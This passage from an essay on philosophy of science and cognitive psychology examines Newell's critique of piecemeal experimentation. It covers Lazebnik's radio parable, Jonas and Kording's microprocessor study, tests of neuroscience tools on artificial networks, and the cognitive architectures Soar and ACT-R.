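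This was a small study, and nobody had predicted that people would switch in that direction. The method also depends on selective influence, the assumption that making one item harder doesn't change how long the other takes. The capacity-sharing model violates this assumption, because a hard item takes up capacity that the other could have used. In that model, the total time is the total work divided by the capacity, however the items share it, so the delays add as they do in serial search. The method can therefore give good evidence against serial search, but data that look serial might still come from people who process all the items at once and divide their capacity among them.

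*Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". It also listed three other properties that psychologists had often confused with the choice between serial and parallel: when the search stops, whether the comparisons affect one another, and how much capacity is available. The apparent yes-or-no question was therefore at least four questions, which researchers have to consider together.

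Newell was too pessimistic if he meant that such questions never become clearer. By 1990 psychologists knew which data could not settle this one, and had designed experiments that often could. But they did not get the single yes-or-no answer that a player of twenty questions expects. Townsend warned that the answers might be only "local", since small changes in an experiment often change the result. In his own work with Joan Snodgrass, people seemed to compare simple patterns in parallel and complex ones serially. He thought psychologists should use both decisive tests and fuller models that predict many results at once, because each approach makes up for the other's weaknesses.

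### What one test can show

Even a well-designed experiment with a clear result may be weaker evidence about a theory than it seems. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. They need other assumptions to derive a prediction, such as assumptions about their instruments, and if the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to all our beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

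One of Platt's own examples is the structure of benzene, which has six carbon atoms in a ring. Chemists wondered whether single and double bonds alternate around the ring or all six bonds are alike. Attaching two different groups of atoms to the ring should produce five distinct compounds if the bonds alternate, and three if they are all alike. Chemists found three, and Platt presented this as a decisive result that needed no measurement. But in 1872 August Kekulé, who had proposed the alternating bonds, suggested that the single and double bonds keep changing places, which would make some of the five compounds the same. The count ruled out alternating bonds only if they stay in place.

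To see how much these extra assumptions can matter, suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being true and its prediction depends on ten other assumptions, each with an independent 95% chance of holding. The chance that all ten hold is about 60%. If the prediction fails whenever the theory or any of the assumptions is false, then after one failure the theory still has about a 29% chance of being true. The failure is strong evidence against the theory but doesn't rule it out, whereas a negative result at a fork in Platt's tree is supposed to exclude a hypothesis outright.

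Scientists can improve these odds by checking the assumptions separately. Meselson and Stahl could run DNA of known density through the same centrifuge. Psychologists find this harder when the assumption is about how a person did the task, because they usually infer the person's method from the same response times they use to test the theory.

The "crud factor" weakens the evidence from successful tests, as Duhem's problem does for failed ones. The American psychologist Paul Meehl took the term from his colleague David Lykken and used it for the tendency of almost everything about people to correlate slightly with almost everything else. Meehl and Lykken examined 15 facts about some 57,000 Minnesota high-school students, including family background, leisure activities and college plans. All 105 pairs of facts showed a statistically significant relationship.

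With a sample that large, a theory that predicts only that two things are related can hardly fail. A theory that also predicts the direction of the relation has about a 50% chance of passing even if it is worthless. If the theory had a 50% chance of being true before the test, and a true theory would always pass, the test yields 0.31 bits on average. A researcher who counts each such success as one bit overestimates progress by a factor of about three.

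The crud factor is mostly a problem for studies that compare people as they are. Randomly assigning people to conditions breaks many of these background correlations, and the papers at the 1972 symposium mainly reported experiments. Experimenters can also test more precise predictions. For example, the hypothesis of a self-terminating search predicted that "yes" responses would slow down at half the rate of "no" responses, and Sternberg rejected it because his data didn't show this pattern. A false theory is unlikely to pass such a test by luck.

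### Simon's reply and the historical defence

Herbert Simon answered his collaborator Newell in "How to Win at Twenty Questions with Nature", the last chapter of Cole's (1980) edited volume on fluent speech. Simon argued that there is a way to win and that other chapters in the volume demonstrated it. He named John Sorensen and William Cooper's work on how sentence structure affects the pitch of the voice, David Fay's on how speakers perform grammatical transformations, and a study by Sternberg and three colleagues that compared speech with typing.

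The comparison of speech and typing shows most clearly how results from different experiments might combine into one explanation. When people prepare a short sequence of spoken words or keystrokes and produce it as fast as they can, they take longer to start if the sequence is longer. An explanation in terms of the tongue or the fingers alone cannot account for both results. The results suggest that the two tasks share something, perhaps a stage at which people retrieve the next part of a plan they have already made. Newell had looked for this sort of connection among the 1972 papers and not found it.

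It is good evidence that piecemeal experiments can constrain one another, but Sternberg and his colleagues had made the connection themselves. They studied both tasks with similar procedures and measured the same quantities in milliseconds. Most of the papers Newell had in mind came from people who had not coordinated their work in this way. In his own chapter in Cole's volume, Newell instead related Harpy, a speech-recognition program, to human cognition.

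Other defenders appeal to the history of experiment. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that experimenters spend much of their effort creating phenomena and making them stable, often before anyone has a good theory of them. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described part of this work as removing the influence of "disturbing agents". If they are right, a literature full of exceptions and contradictions may just be at an early stage.

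The thermometer is a good example. Instrument makers in the eighteenth century wanted to mark the boiling point of water on their scales, but the temperature of boiling water varied. By changing the conditions and comparing the readings, experimenters learned that it depended on the air pressure, the vessel, and the amount of air dissolved in the water. In the 1770s a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, because the steam's temperature was steadier. They all worked without anything like the modern theory of heat, and their better measurements later helped others improve the theory.

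Some memory researchers think their own field has developed in the same way. They began with a few standard tasks and simple materials, such as lists of common words, and then tracked down the exceptions one by one. Their theories helped them decide what to control by specifying which variables should not matter. These researchers doubt that anyone would have found Newton's laws of motion by running huge experiments on objects of every shape and surface in every kind of fluid. They can also point to decay versus interference, one of the oppositions on Newell's list. For short-term memory of words, the evidence has moved a long way towards interference, although some psychologists still defend decay.

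This historical argument is a strong defence of experiments that establish phenomena, which Newell also wanted more of, but a weaker defence of the belief that mechanisms will follow. Many people did useful work on thermometers before anyone could explain heat, and a psychologist may likewise know exactly when an effect appears without knowing what produces it. The argument also has no time limit, so someone can always use it to claim that a field with contradictory results needs more time, which will be true of some fields and false of others. Instrument makers could at least check their progress by putting two thermometers in the same steam and seeing whether the readings agreed.

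### Which fields meet the conditions?

A chemistry student identifying an unknown sample comes closest to playing twenty questions. Earlier chemists have supplied the list of possible substances, each reagent rules out some of them, and the student can repeat a doubtful test with a fresh portion. Testing one hypothesis after another works so well here because other people have already done the research, and the student only has to identify which known substance is in the tube.

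Molecular biologists in the 1950s did not have a complete list of possible mechanisms, but the chemistry of DNA and proteins left few plausible ones. Biologists could also isolate the molecules from most of what normally surrounds them in a cell, and they could safely average over billions of bacteria, provided that all of them copied their DNA in the same way. At the 1958 meeting where Szilard spoke, a cell biologist protested that no two cells have the same properties. Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, answered that researchers should study the simplest system that has the property they care about. That was good advice for studying DNA replication, since even the simplest bacterium has to copy its DNA, but it is less helpful when the property of interest arises only from many parts working together.

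Testing one hypothesis after another suits particle physics even better. All electrons are identical, so physicists don't face the problem of subjects who use different strategies. Some of their questions also have only two possible answers. In the 1950s, they asked whether certain reactions would look the same in a mirror. Platt recounts that Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich thought of one of the decisive experiments over supper, had rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and by four in the morning were seeing signals showing that the answer was no.

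Some areas of psychology satisfy these conditions. Platt counted Maxwell's work on colour vision among the successes of strong inference. Maxwell showed that a person with normal vision needs exactly three colours of light to match other colours. The possible answers were small whole numbers, people could repeat their matches reliably, and they had little opportunity to do the task another way. Physiologists later found three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the eye.

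Few of the tasks at the 1972 symposium were like that, because people can do most of them by several methods. Researchers can still use such tasks to decide between rival theories if they hold the method fixed, or identify it each time, and show that the theories predict different data. But the result then applies only to that method under those conditions, and researchers still have to work out how it fits with the other results.

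## Can standard experiments recover a mechanism that is already known?

Nobody could check whether the experiments of 1972 were leading towards the mechanisms of the mind, because nobody knew what those mechanisms were. Some later critics avoided this problem by asking what biologists or neuroscientists would learn if they used their usual methods to study a machine that people had designed and already understood. The results have to be judged against a standard, and philosophers of science have supplied one by working out what a description of a mechanism must contain.

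### What a mechanistic account contains

Meselson and Stahl's experiment showed that each new DNA molecule has one old strand and one new one, but not how this happens. The mechanism begins when the double helix unwinds and exposes its chemical bases, which carry slight charges. Matching bases bond to them, and after several more stages there are two identical helices. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) use this example to illustrate their definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Many philosophers have since adopted or amended this definition. Others prefer the terms parts and operations, but nearly all include organisation. The parts have to be in the right places, and the operations have to happen in the right order, at the right speed and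 for long enough.

An account may fall short of this because it is only a sketch, with gaps in it. Craver warns in *When mechanistic models explain* that words like "encode", "process" and "inhibit" can hide the gaps. These words are harmless while everyone remembers that they stand for something unknown, but people who forget this have only the illusion of understanding.

An account may also have no gaps and still be false. A "how-possibly" model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, and a "how-actually" model describes the ones that do. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, but most people don't multiply that way. Nor do good predictions show that a model describes the actual mechanism. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre, and one can derive electrical properties of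 neurons in many other species from them. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the impulse. Craver agrees and thinks the explanation came later, as other researchers discovered the details of the mechanism.

Machamer and colleagues also describe a case in which piecemeal work did fill the gaps, the discovery of how cells make proteins. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that included the energy source and the place in the cell where amino acids join up, but no step that put the amino acids in order. Watson's 1954 diagram had such a step. He supposed that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, had holes of different shapes, and that each kind of amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it. Biologists soon found evidence against this how-possibly model. The RNA at the site was very similar across species, so it was unlikely to have enough differently shaped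 holes to make all their different proteins.

The parts missing from both diagrams were messenger RNA, which carries a copy of the sequence from the DNA, and transfer RNAs, which bring the amino acids. The missing operation was weak chemical bonding between the two. Zamecnik later compared the biochemists and the molecular biologists to teams building a railway from opposite ends. Both groups ran one experiment after another, much as Newell's psychologists did, but they knew that loose amino acids went in and an ordered chain came out, and they could identify the step they had not explained.

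Some philosophers deny that every good explanation describes a mechanism. For example, the citizens of Königsberg could never find a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Such a walk is possible only if no more than two areas of land have an odd number of bridges, and all four of Königsberg's did. Describing the walkers' legs or brains would add nothing to this explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), whose authors are sympathetic to mechanism, replies that abstract models can convey information about how a mechanism is organised, and that an explanation usually draws on several kinds of model. But it leaves open whether all such explanations fit the mechanists' account.

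Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes a different complaint, that the mechanists have not said enough to separate good explanations from inadequate ones. The tests on machines show that a complete list of parts and connections can be an inadequate explanation.

### The biologists and the radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, and a senior scientist had warned him that fields like his reach a stage where people understand less as they learn more facts. Lazebnik suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) tried their approach on a problem with a known solution by imagining biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio. They know only that it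 is a box that is supposed to play music.

The biologists get a grant to buy many identical working radios. They open them and sort the hundred or so components into families by shape and colour. Then they remove components one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see which kinds of damage stop the music. One researcher happens to find a wire that the radio cannot play without. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object and shows that some radios need it instead. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs.

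Lazebnik doesn't say what these objects are, but they are presumably the two aerials of a portable radio, one for each waveband. If so, both camps are right about their own radios, like the laboratories that disagreed about worked examples. The camps also face the problem Newell raised about methods, because a radio can produce music in two ways and they don't know which one is in use.

In the end the biologists have catalogued every component and connection, and recorded what happens when they remove each one. This is enough to repair some radios. If a part is red in the working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, they can replace it. But some components are adjustable, and a badly adjusted one looks normal and has the usual connections. Suppose a radio plays music only when two dials are both set correctly, and both are now set wrong. Someone who tries every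 position of one dial, puts it back, and then tries the other will never hear anything.

Lazebnik thought an engineer could repair the radio because engineers have a better language for describing systems. Their circuit diagrams use standard symbols and give the value of each component, so anyone with the training can calculate what the circuit should do. Biologists, by contrast, draw the protein they study in the middle of a page and connect it to everything else with arrows.

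The story is only a thought experiment, and Lazebnik chose what his biologists would overlook. He may also give the notation too much credit. Engineers already know that a radio has to pick out a signal and amplify it, and they can recognise an amplifier in a circuit they have never seen. A biologist who learned the notation but not these ideas would draw neater diagrams and still be just as confused. Lazebnik also admits that the diagram for this particular radio had been lost, which partly explained why the radio was still broken.

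### The neuroscientists and the microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied Lazebnik's idea to a real device, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari video game system of the 1970s. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal with three behaviours, the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, because the simulation was too slow and did not include the controls.

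Any student of computer engineering knows what a good account of this chip looks like. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the circuits needed to carry it out. For example, one instruction may add two numbers held in small stores called registers, and the next may save the result. Then the cycle repeats. Each circuit can also be explained in terms of smaller ones. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard techniques of neuroscience would lead them towards this account.

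Jonas and Kording already had what many neuroscientists dream of, a complete wiring diagram. An algorithm that sorts components by their connections, applied to one region of the chip, found several types of transistor. Some of these types corresponded to a job, such as holding a value between steps. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording could not infer from these groups how the processor works. They needed the wiring diagram to build the simulation, which let them predict everything the chip would do, but the diagram explained very little of that behavior.

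Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. A neuroscientist might be tempted to call some of those 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors". (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

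That would be a mistake, and simple arithmetic shows how it could arise. The chip adds in binary, where 3 is 011 and 1 is 001. Adding them requires a carry from the twos column to the fours column, which gives 100, or 4. If a damaged transistor blocks that carry, the answer is 0. But 2 + 1 and 4 + 1 still come out right, because neither needs that carry. So a game that has to add 3 and 1 while it starts up may crash, and a game that doesn't will run normally, even though the transistor isn't specific to either game.

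The numbers also depend on how Jonas and Kording damaged the chip and what they counted as a working game. They forced each transistor permanently on instead of removing it, so a transistor that is normally on during the test would look unnecessary. They counted a game as working if it drew its first picture, so some of the 1,565 "unnecessary" transistors may be essential later in the game.

Jonas and Kording then measured tuning, which is how a component's activity varies with some property of the outside world. Neuroscientists have long used this method to study neurons that respond to particular sights or places. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. They displayed five of these, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting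 the brightness. The pattern probably arose because the chip did different things at different stages of the game, and the picture happened to be brighter at some stages than at others.

Next, they analyzed 64 transistors together. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but a model that assumed the transistors acted independently failed badly at predicting how often many of them would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination in the group in real neurons, and have hoped that it would reveal how neurons interact. In the chip, the combination came from very simple interactions but did not reveal what those interactions were.

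Brain scans and electrodes often record the combined activity of a whole region, so Jonas and Kording averaged transistor activity within each of several areas of the chip. The averages looked surprisingly like brain recordings, with rhythms that differed from region to region. Neuroscientists sometimes take such rhythms as a clue to how regions compute or communicate, but in the chip they were by-products.

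Jonas and Kording also applied Granger causality to these averages, which tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's activity beyond what the second region's own past can predict. The method correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But for *Donkey Kong* it suggested communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

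Finally, they applied dimensionality reduction to all 3,510 transistors at once. This method looks for a few underlying patterns that together account for most of the activity, and they extracted six from *Space Invaders*. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. This was a real success, but it relied partly on prior knowledge of the chip. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and without the list of 25 signals, a researcher would not have known what any of the patterns represented.

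Jonas and Kording concluded that the techniques revealed plenty of structure but left them far short of understanding the processor. This is a judgement, because they had no scale for measuring understanding, and a reader could fairly give the techniques more credit for finding the clock, the memory signal and the correct causal links. It is harder to dispute that none of the analyses led to the processor's cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions.

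### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept the obvious objection that brains differ from processors, and they advise caution about generalising. Neurons are noisy and work in parallel, a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. But Jonas and Kording point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of component and no randomness, and experimenters can do anything they like to it.

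Evolution might still have made brains easier to analyse. Simon gave a reason to expect this in 1969, with a parable about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. One builds each watch as a whole and has to start again after every interruption, while the other assembles small, stable units and loses only the unit in hand. Simon thought that evolution would favour the second kind of construction for similar reasons, so living things should consist largely of parts within parts. If he was right, a neuroscientist can hope to study the parts separately. But the 6502 is also clearly divided into a few modules, and the techniques did not find most of them.

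Another objection is that a video game is a bad choice of behaviour. Even the start of *Donkey Kong* uses many of the chip's operations, so damage to almost any of them can stop it. Jonas and Kording largely concede this, and say that disabling transistors could have told them more if they had made the processor repeat one arithmetical operation. They reply that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because even a simple laboratory task usually requires an animal to see, pay attention, decide and move. This is a good defence of the comparison, but it means that their results count against the techniques only as applied to complicated behaviour.

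Looking for a game in the chip is also a problem because the same processor runs all three games, which differ in the programs it reads from memory. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) discusses the chip study in connection with Sternberg's distinction between processors and the processes they implement, and asks whether examining processors is the best way to discover the processes that govern behaviour. Examining the 6502 is plainly not the best way to learn the rules of *Donkey Kong*. Brains don't separate hardware and software so neatly, but the problem carries over to the extent that, as Newell had argued, people can do one task by several methods with the same mental equipment.

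Combining several techniques may not reveal the mechanism either. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had already imagined several specialists studying the same computers. One of them examines a hundred machines that have been hit with hammers, picks out the few that have trouble only with their screens, and finds that they all have damaged video cards. The specialist correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, which would help anyone repairing a computer. After more discoveries like this, the specialists know which regions are necessary for which functions, but they still have no idea how a computer works. Brown concludes that neuroscientists keep discovering effects without a comparably strong theory to derive them from, which is close to what Newell told psychologists.

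### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Jonas and Kording suggested that neuroscientists should test their methods on machines like the 6502 before trusting them on brains. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed using artificial neural networks instead. These networks consist of simple units that add up weighted inputs from one another, with the weights set by a training procedure. They resemble brains more than chips do, and experimenters can record or alter every unit.

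Nobody designs the method a trained network uses, so researchers usually have no known answer to check their findings against. Lindsay counts this as an advantage. Researchers who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing, as Jonas and Kording could have done when they matched their patterns to known signals. They may also develop tools that find only the kinds of mechanism they already expect. Lindsay proposes instead that researchers use each tool to form a hypothesis about the network, then test that hypothesis by intervening on the network.

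Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis might separate the network's activity into patterns that depend on the digit and patterns that depend on the noise. If this interpretation is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at recognising digits. Lindsay ranks the possible outcomes. In the worst case, the analysis yields nothing anyone can interpret. In better cases, it offers some intuition or suggests a definite experiment, and in the best case, the experiment confirms what the analysis suggested. She wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and report every result, because otherwise the failures will go unpublished.

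The proposal guards against a danger Craver described in a line Lindsay quotes: "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding." But a successful intervention can leave most of the mechanism unknown. If removing the noise patterns improves the network, that confirms something about where the noise is but doesn't explain how the network tells a 3 from an 8. Researchers therefore also have a reason to use systems whose mechanism is already known, including networks in which somebody deliberately planted one. Some tools also don't suit ordinary artificial networks, which have no natural rhythms and usually no random noise.

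By 2022 a few tests of this kind had produced results. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which neurons that responded strongly to one thing were much less important for processing it than neuroscientists had long assumed. Such selectivity was sometimes associated with worse performance. Another study examined a popular way of comparing two neural systems by the similarity of their internal activity, and found that features unrelated to the networks' function affected the result. An analysis of how the activity changed over time was more consistent. These tests can therefore distinguish better tools from worse ones.

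### Where the fault lies

Testing one part at a time caused some of these failures, including the *Donkey Kong* transistors and the quarrel over the radio's two aerials. It also misses any part that has a backup, since removing either one leaves the other to do the work. Testing every pair of transistors in the 6502 would find simple backups, but it would take more than six million simulations for each game, and the results would still need interpreting. Recording more parts together doesn't by itself reveal how they are organised either. Jonas and Kording did no better at finding the chip's organisation when they analysed all the transistors at once.

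Transistors may be the wrong level of description, since engineers explain the chip in terms of registers and adders and seldom mention single transistors unless one is faulty. But moving up a level did not solve the problem. Jonas and Kording ran their Granger analysis on recordings from circuits whose functions they already knew, an advantage most neuroscientists lack, and still got a mixture of true and false connections.

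A more radical possibility is that no useful level of description exists. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that there are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to play without losing. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a system able to recognise thousands of kinds of object is more like Go, because its knowledge comes from a complicated world and may not compress into anything a person could follow. They recommend studying how brains learn instead. Lindsay thinks there should at least be some description shorter than a list of every weight and activity. Whoever is right about brains, the lack of a short description cannot explain the failures on the 6502, because undergraduates learn a short description of that chip.

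All the analyses lacked a hypothesis about how the chip's operations fit together. The cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions is the chip's control structure, and control structure is what Newell thought was missing from psychology. In their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described the usual search for a mechanism. Scientists divide the behaviour into simpler functions, look for the parts that perform each one, and revise the division if it doesn't work. Jonas and Kording deliberately followed common practice and looked for the parts responsible for a whole game, without dividing it up first. They thought a better theory was the most obvious thing that would have helped. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

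They did not run that version of the study, so the evidence for this diagnosis is indirect. In such a study, someone who suspects that the chip adds in binary could disable a single transistor and have the chip do one sum after another. If 2 + 1 and 4 + 1 come out right and 3 + 1 comes out as 0, the transistor probably belongs to the carry from the twos to the fours. The damage and the technique are the same as before, but the result now identifies the transistor's job.

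This depends on someone guessing that there is an adder. Jonas and Kording thought that if the brain is simple, neuroscientists might eventually reach the right model of it by guessing and testing. If it isn't simple, they warned, there are so many possible models that the guessing might never converge.

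## Have models of the whole mind done better?

Newell also thought psychologists needed better guesses, and he wanted those guesses to be about whole systems. In his 1973 paper, he suggested three approaches. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the experimental task, study every aspect of one complicated task, or write a single program that performs many small tasks. He did not claim to know exactly what would work, but he hoped any of these would require enough detail for one result to limit how people interpreted the next.

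### Newell's three proposals

Several speakers at the symposium presented flow diagrams, with a box for each mental stage and arrows showing the order. Newell thought these were progress but still too loose, because a flow diagram can't do the task. Someone drawing a diagram can label a box "compare" without specifying what gets compared or what happens next, but a programmer has to specify both. Chase and Simon's work on chess came closest to what he wanted, since Simon and Kevin Gilmartin had turned the theory into a simulation that carried out the experimental task. Even so, Newell complained that the simulation's control structure was not a serious model of how people control their own thinking.

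Newell's best example of studying one task as a whole was Donald Dansereau's doctoral thesis on multiplying numbers like 17 × 638 in one's head. One way is to work out 7 × 638 = 4,466, remember it while working out 10 × 638 = 6,380, and add the two to get 10,846. Dansereau's model had at least half a dozen parameters, such as the time to perform an operation or to move a number into or out of memory. He measured each one in a separate small study, rather than adjusting them until the model's times matched people's times. If the model then predicted the wrong time for a whole problem, he could not fix the error by making addition slower, because he had already measured that speed in another experiment.

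Newell also suggested chess, which involves perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. He didn't much mind which task psychologists picked, as long as they settled on one.

The third proposal let psychologists keep their varied small experiments but required one program to do them all. It would have to take in each experiment's instructions as well as carry out the task. Alternatively, somebody could write a program that takes a standard intelligence test.

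### How a production system runs

In 1973 the production system was the only model of human control processes Newell knew of that was detailed enough for this work. It has a working memory, which holds a description of the current situation, and a set of rules called productions, each with a condition and an action. The system repeatedly compares the rules with working memory, picks one whose condition holds, and carries out its action. The action usually changes working memory, and so which rules apply next.

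Three rules are enough to add two numbers by counting on from the larger:

1. If the task is to add two numbers and counting has not begun, set the count to the larger number and the steps left to the smaller.
2. If there are steps left, add one to the count and take one from the steps left.
3. If counting has begun and no steps are left, say the count.

Given 3 + 6, only rule 1 applies, setting the count to 6 with three steps left. Rule 2 then applies three times, taking the count to 7, 8 and 9. No steps are left, so rule 3 applies and the system outputs "nine". This takes five cycles, and any problem whose smaller number is *n* takes *n* + 2 cycles. If every cycle takes the same time, response time rises linearly with the smaller number, which is what psychologists found in children.

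We can now add a fourth rule: if memory contains the answer, say it. At the start of 3 + 6, a child who remembers the answer could use either rule 1 or rule 4, so the system needs a way to choose between them. If its choice varies, the same small program produces two of the methods Siegler found the same children using. In a model like this, each method is a program that the system can run.

### What Soar and ACT-R fix

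Production systems became the core of several cognitive architectures, which are fixed models of memory, operations and control meant to perform many tasks. In the early 1980s Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom began to build Soar. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell presented it as a candidate theory of the whole mind. He argued that such a theory was needed because a person's single mind produces all their behaviour, so a theory of one component "flirts with trouble from the start".

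In Soar, rules propose possible next steps, called operators, and other rules express preferences among them. If the preferences pick out one operator, Soar applies it. If they don't, Soar reaches an impasse and sets a subgoal of resolving it, for instance by trying out each option to see where it leads. When it succeeds, it stores the result as a new rule, so it doesn't reach the same impasse again. This learning makes Soar faster with practice, roughly following a power function, as many psychologists believed human practice did. Soar's proponents cited the match in its favor. But the power function in the human data may have come partly from averaging over learners, in which case Soar's learning mechanism explained a regularity that some of them didn't show.

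ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon over several decades, has separate modules for vision, movement, memory and goals. Its rules can see only the small amount of information each module makes available, and only one rule can act at a time, usually taking 50 milliseconds. It also has equations for memory. Leaving aside the help that related cues give, the activation of a fact is

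*A* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^(−0.5)),

where *t*ⱼ is the time in seconds since the *j*th use of the fact. The time to recall it is *F*e^(−*A*), where *F* is a constant. Suppose *F* is 0.1 seconds. A fact that someone used once, a second ago, takes 0.1 seconds to recall. If the single use was 100 seconds ago, recall takes a full second, and if there were two uses about 100 seconds ago, it takes half a second. The same equations apply whether the fact is a word in a memory experiment or the sum of 3 and 6.

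For each new task, the modeller usually has to write the rules, supply the facts, decide how to represent what the participant sees, and choose values for any parameters the architecture leaves open. Gobet and Lane (2017) point out in *Constructing a Standard Model* that the programmer builds the knowledge in both Soar and ACT-R around goals. Their own architecture, CHREST, acquires much of its knowledge from realistic material, such as chess positions, so the programmer has less freedom.

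Soar and ACT-R only partly carry out Newell's third proposal. He wanted one program that could take the instructions for every experiment, but psychologists mostly use these systems as programming languages and write a new program for each experiment. Both systems improve on Atkinson and Shiffrin's framework, which had no theory of control, but a milder version of the same complaint applies to them.

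### The Newell Test

Newell had also drawn up two overlapping lists of 13 things that a theory of the mind should account for. He did so partly because a theory can fit an experiment's results perfectly and still describe a mind that could not function. For example, a model of short-term memory might predict which words people forget from a list, yet imply that nobody could follow a story.

In 2003 Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere reduced the lists to 12 criteria, suggested how to judge each one, and called the result the Newell Test. For "real-time performance", they asked whether a theory could respond as fast as people do, given its own assumptions about speed. For language, they suggested giving the theory something like a school reading test. They then graded ACT-R and classical connectionism, the work of the 1980s and 1990s that modelled the mind as a network of simple units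 learning from examples.

| Criterion | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge base | Worse | Mixed |
| Dynamic behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
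| Learning | Better | Better |
| Development | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Brain realisation | Best | Worse |

Each theory gets one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst", so adding up the grades doesn't produce a winner. The grades are more useful as a list of what each theory's supporters had neglected. ACT-R's own developers thought it had little to offer on language or on how children's minds develop, which are large gaps in a theory of the whole mind. Anderson and Lebiere also warned that a system might satisfy every criterion and still not work the way people do. That possibility was remote in 2003 but became much less so once language models could pass reading tests.

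### Chess and video games

Newell had worked on chess long before he recommended it. According to AI Magazine, he, Shaw and Simon wrote a program in the late 1950s to simulate human players, and it never played remarkably well. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters chose better moves than strong amateurs but searched in much the same way, and that nobody in either group examined more than about a hundred positions. Masters could also reproduce a position from a real game almost perfectly after looking at it for a few seconds. Chase and Simon proposed that masters have stored a huge number of familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and that recognising one brings a suitable move to mind.

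CHREST develops this idea. It simulates where a player's eyes move on the board, holds only a few items in short-term memory, and learns its chunks from chess positions. Its developers compare its accuracy in recalling positions with that of players of different strengths. Research on chess has therefore built on earlier results better than most of the lines of work on Newell's lists. But recalling a position is only part of playing, and the computers that mastered the game worked differently. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play the complete game, but it examined about 200 million positions a second, so its method explains almost nothing about how Kasparov played.

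Some psychologists have since proposed replacing chess with video games. In *Game-XP*, Gray, Perez and colleagues (2017) argued that action games are the sort of task Newell had in mind and come with enormous amounts of data. One of their contributors used records from 539,000 matches of *League of Legends*, a team game, to separate each player's skill from the team's. Another described an architecture that controls Super Mario, learns about his world from experience, and can describe what it has learned.

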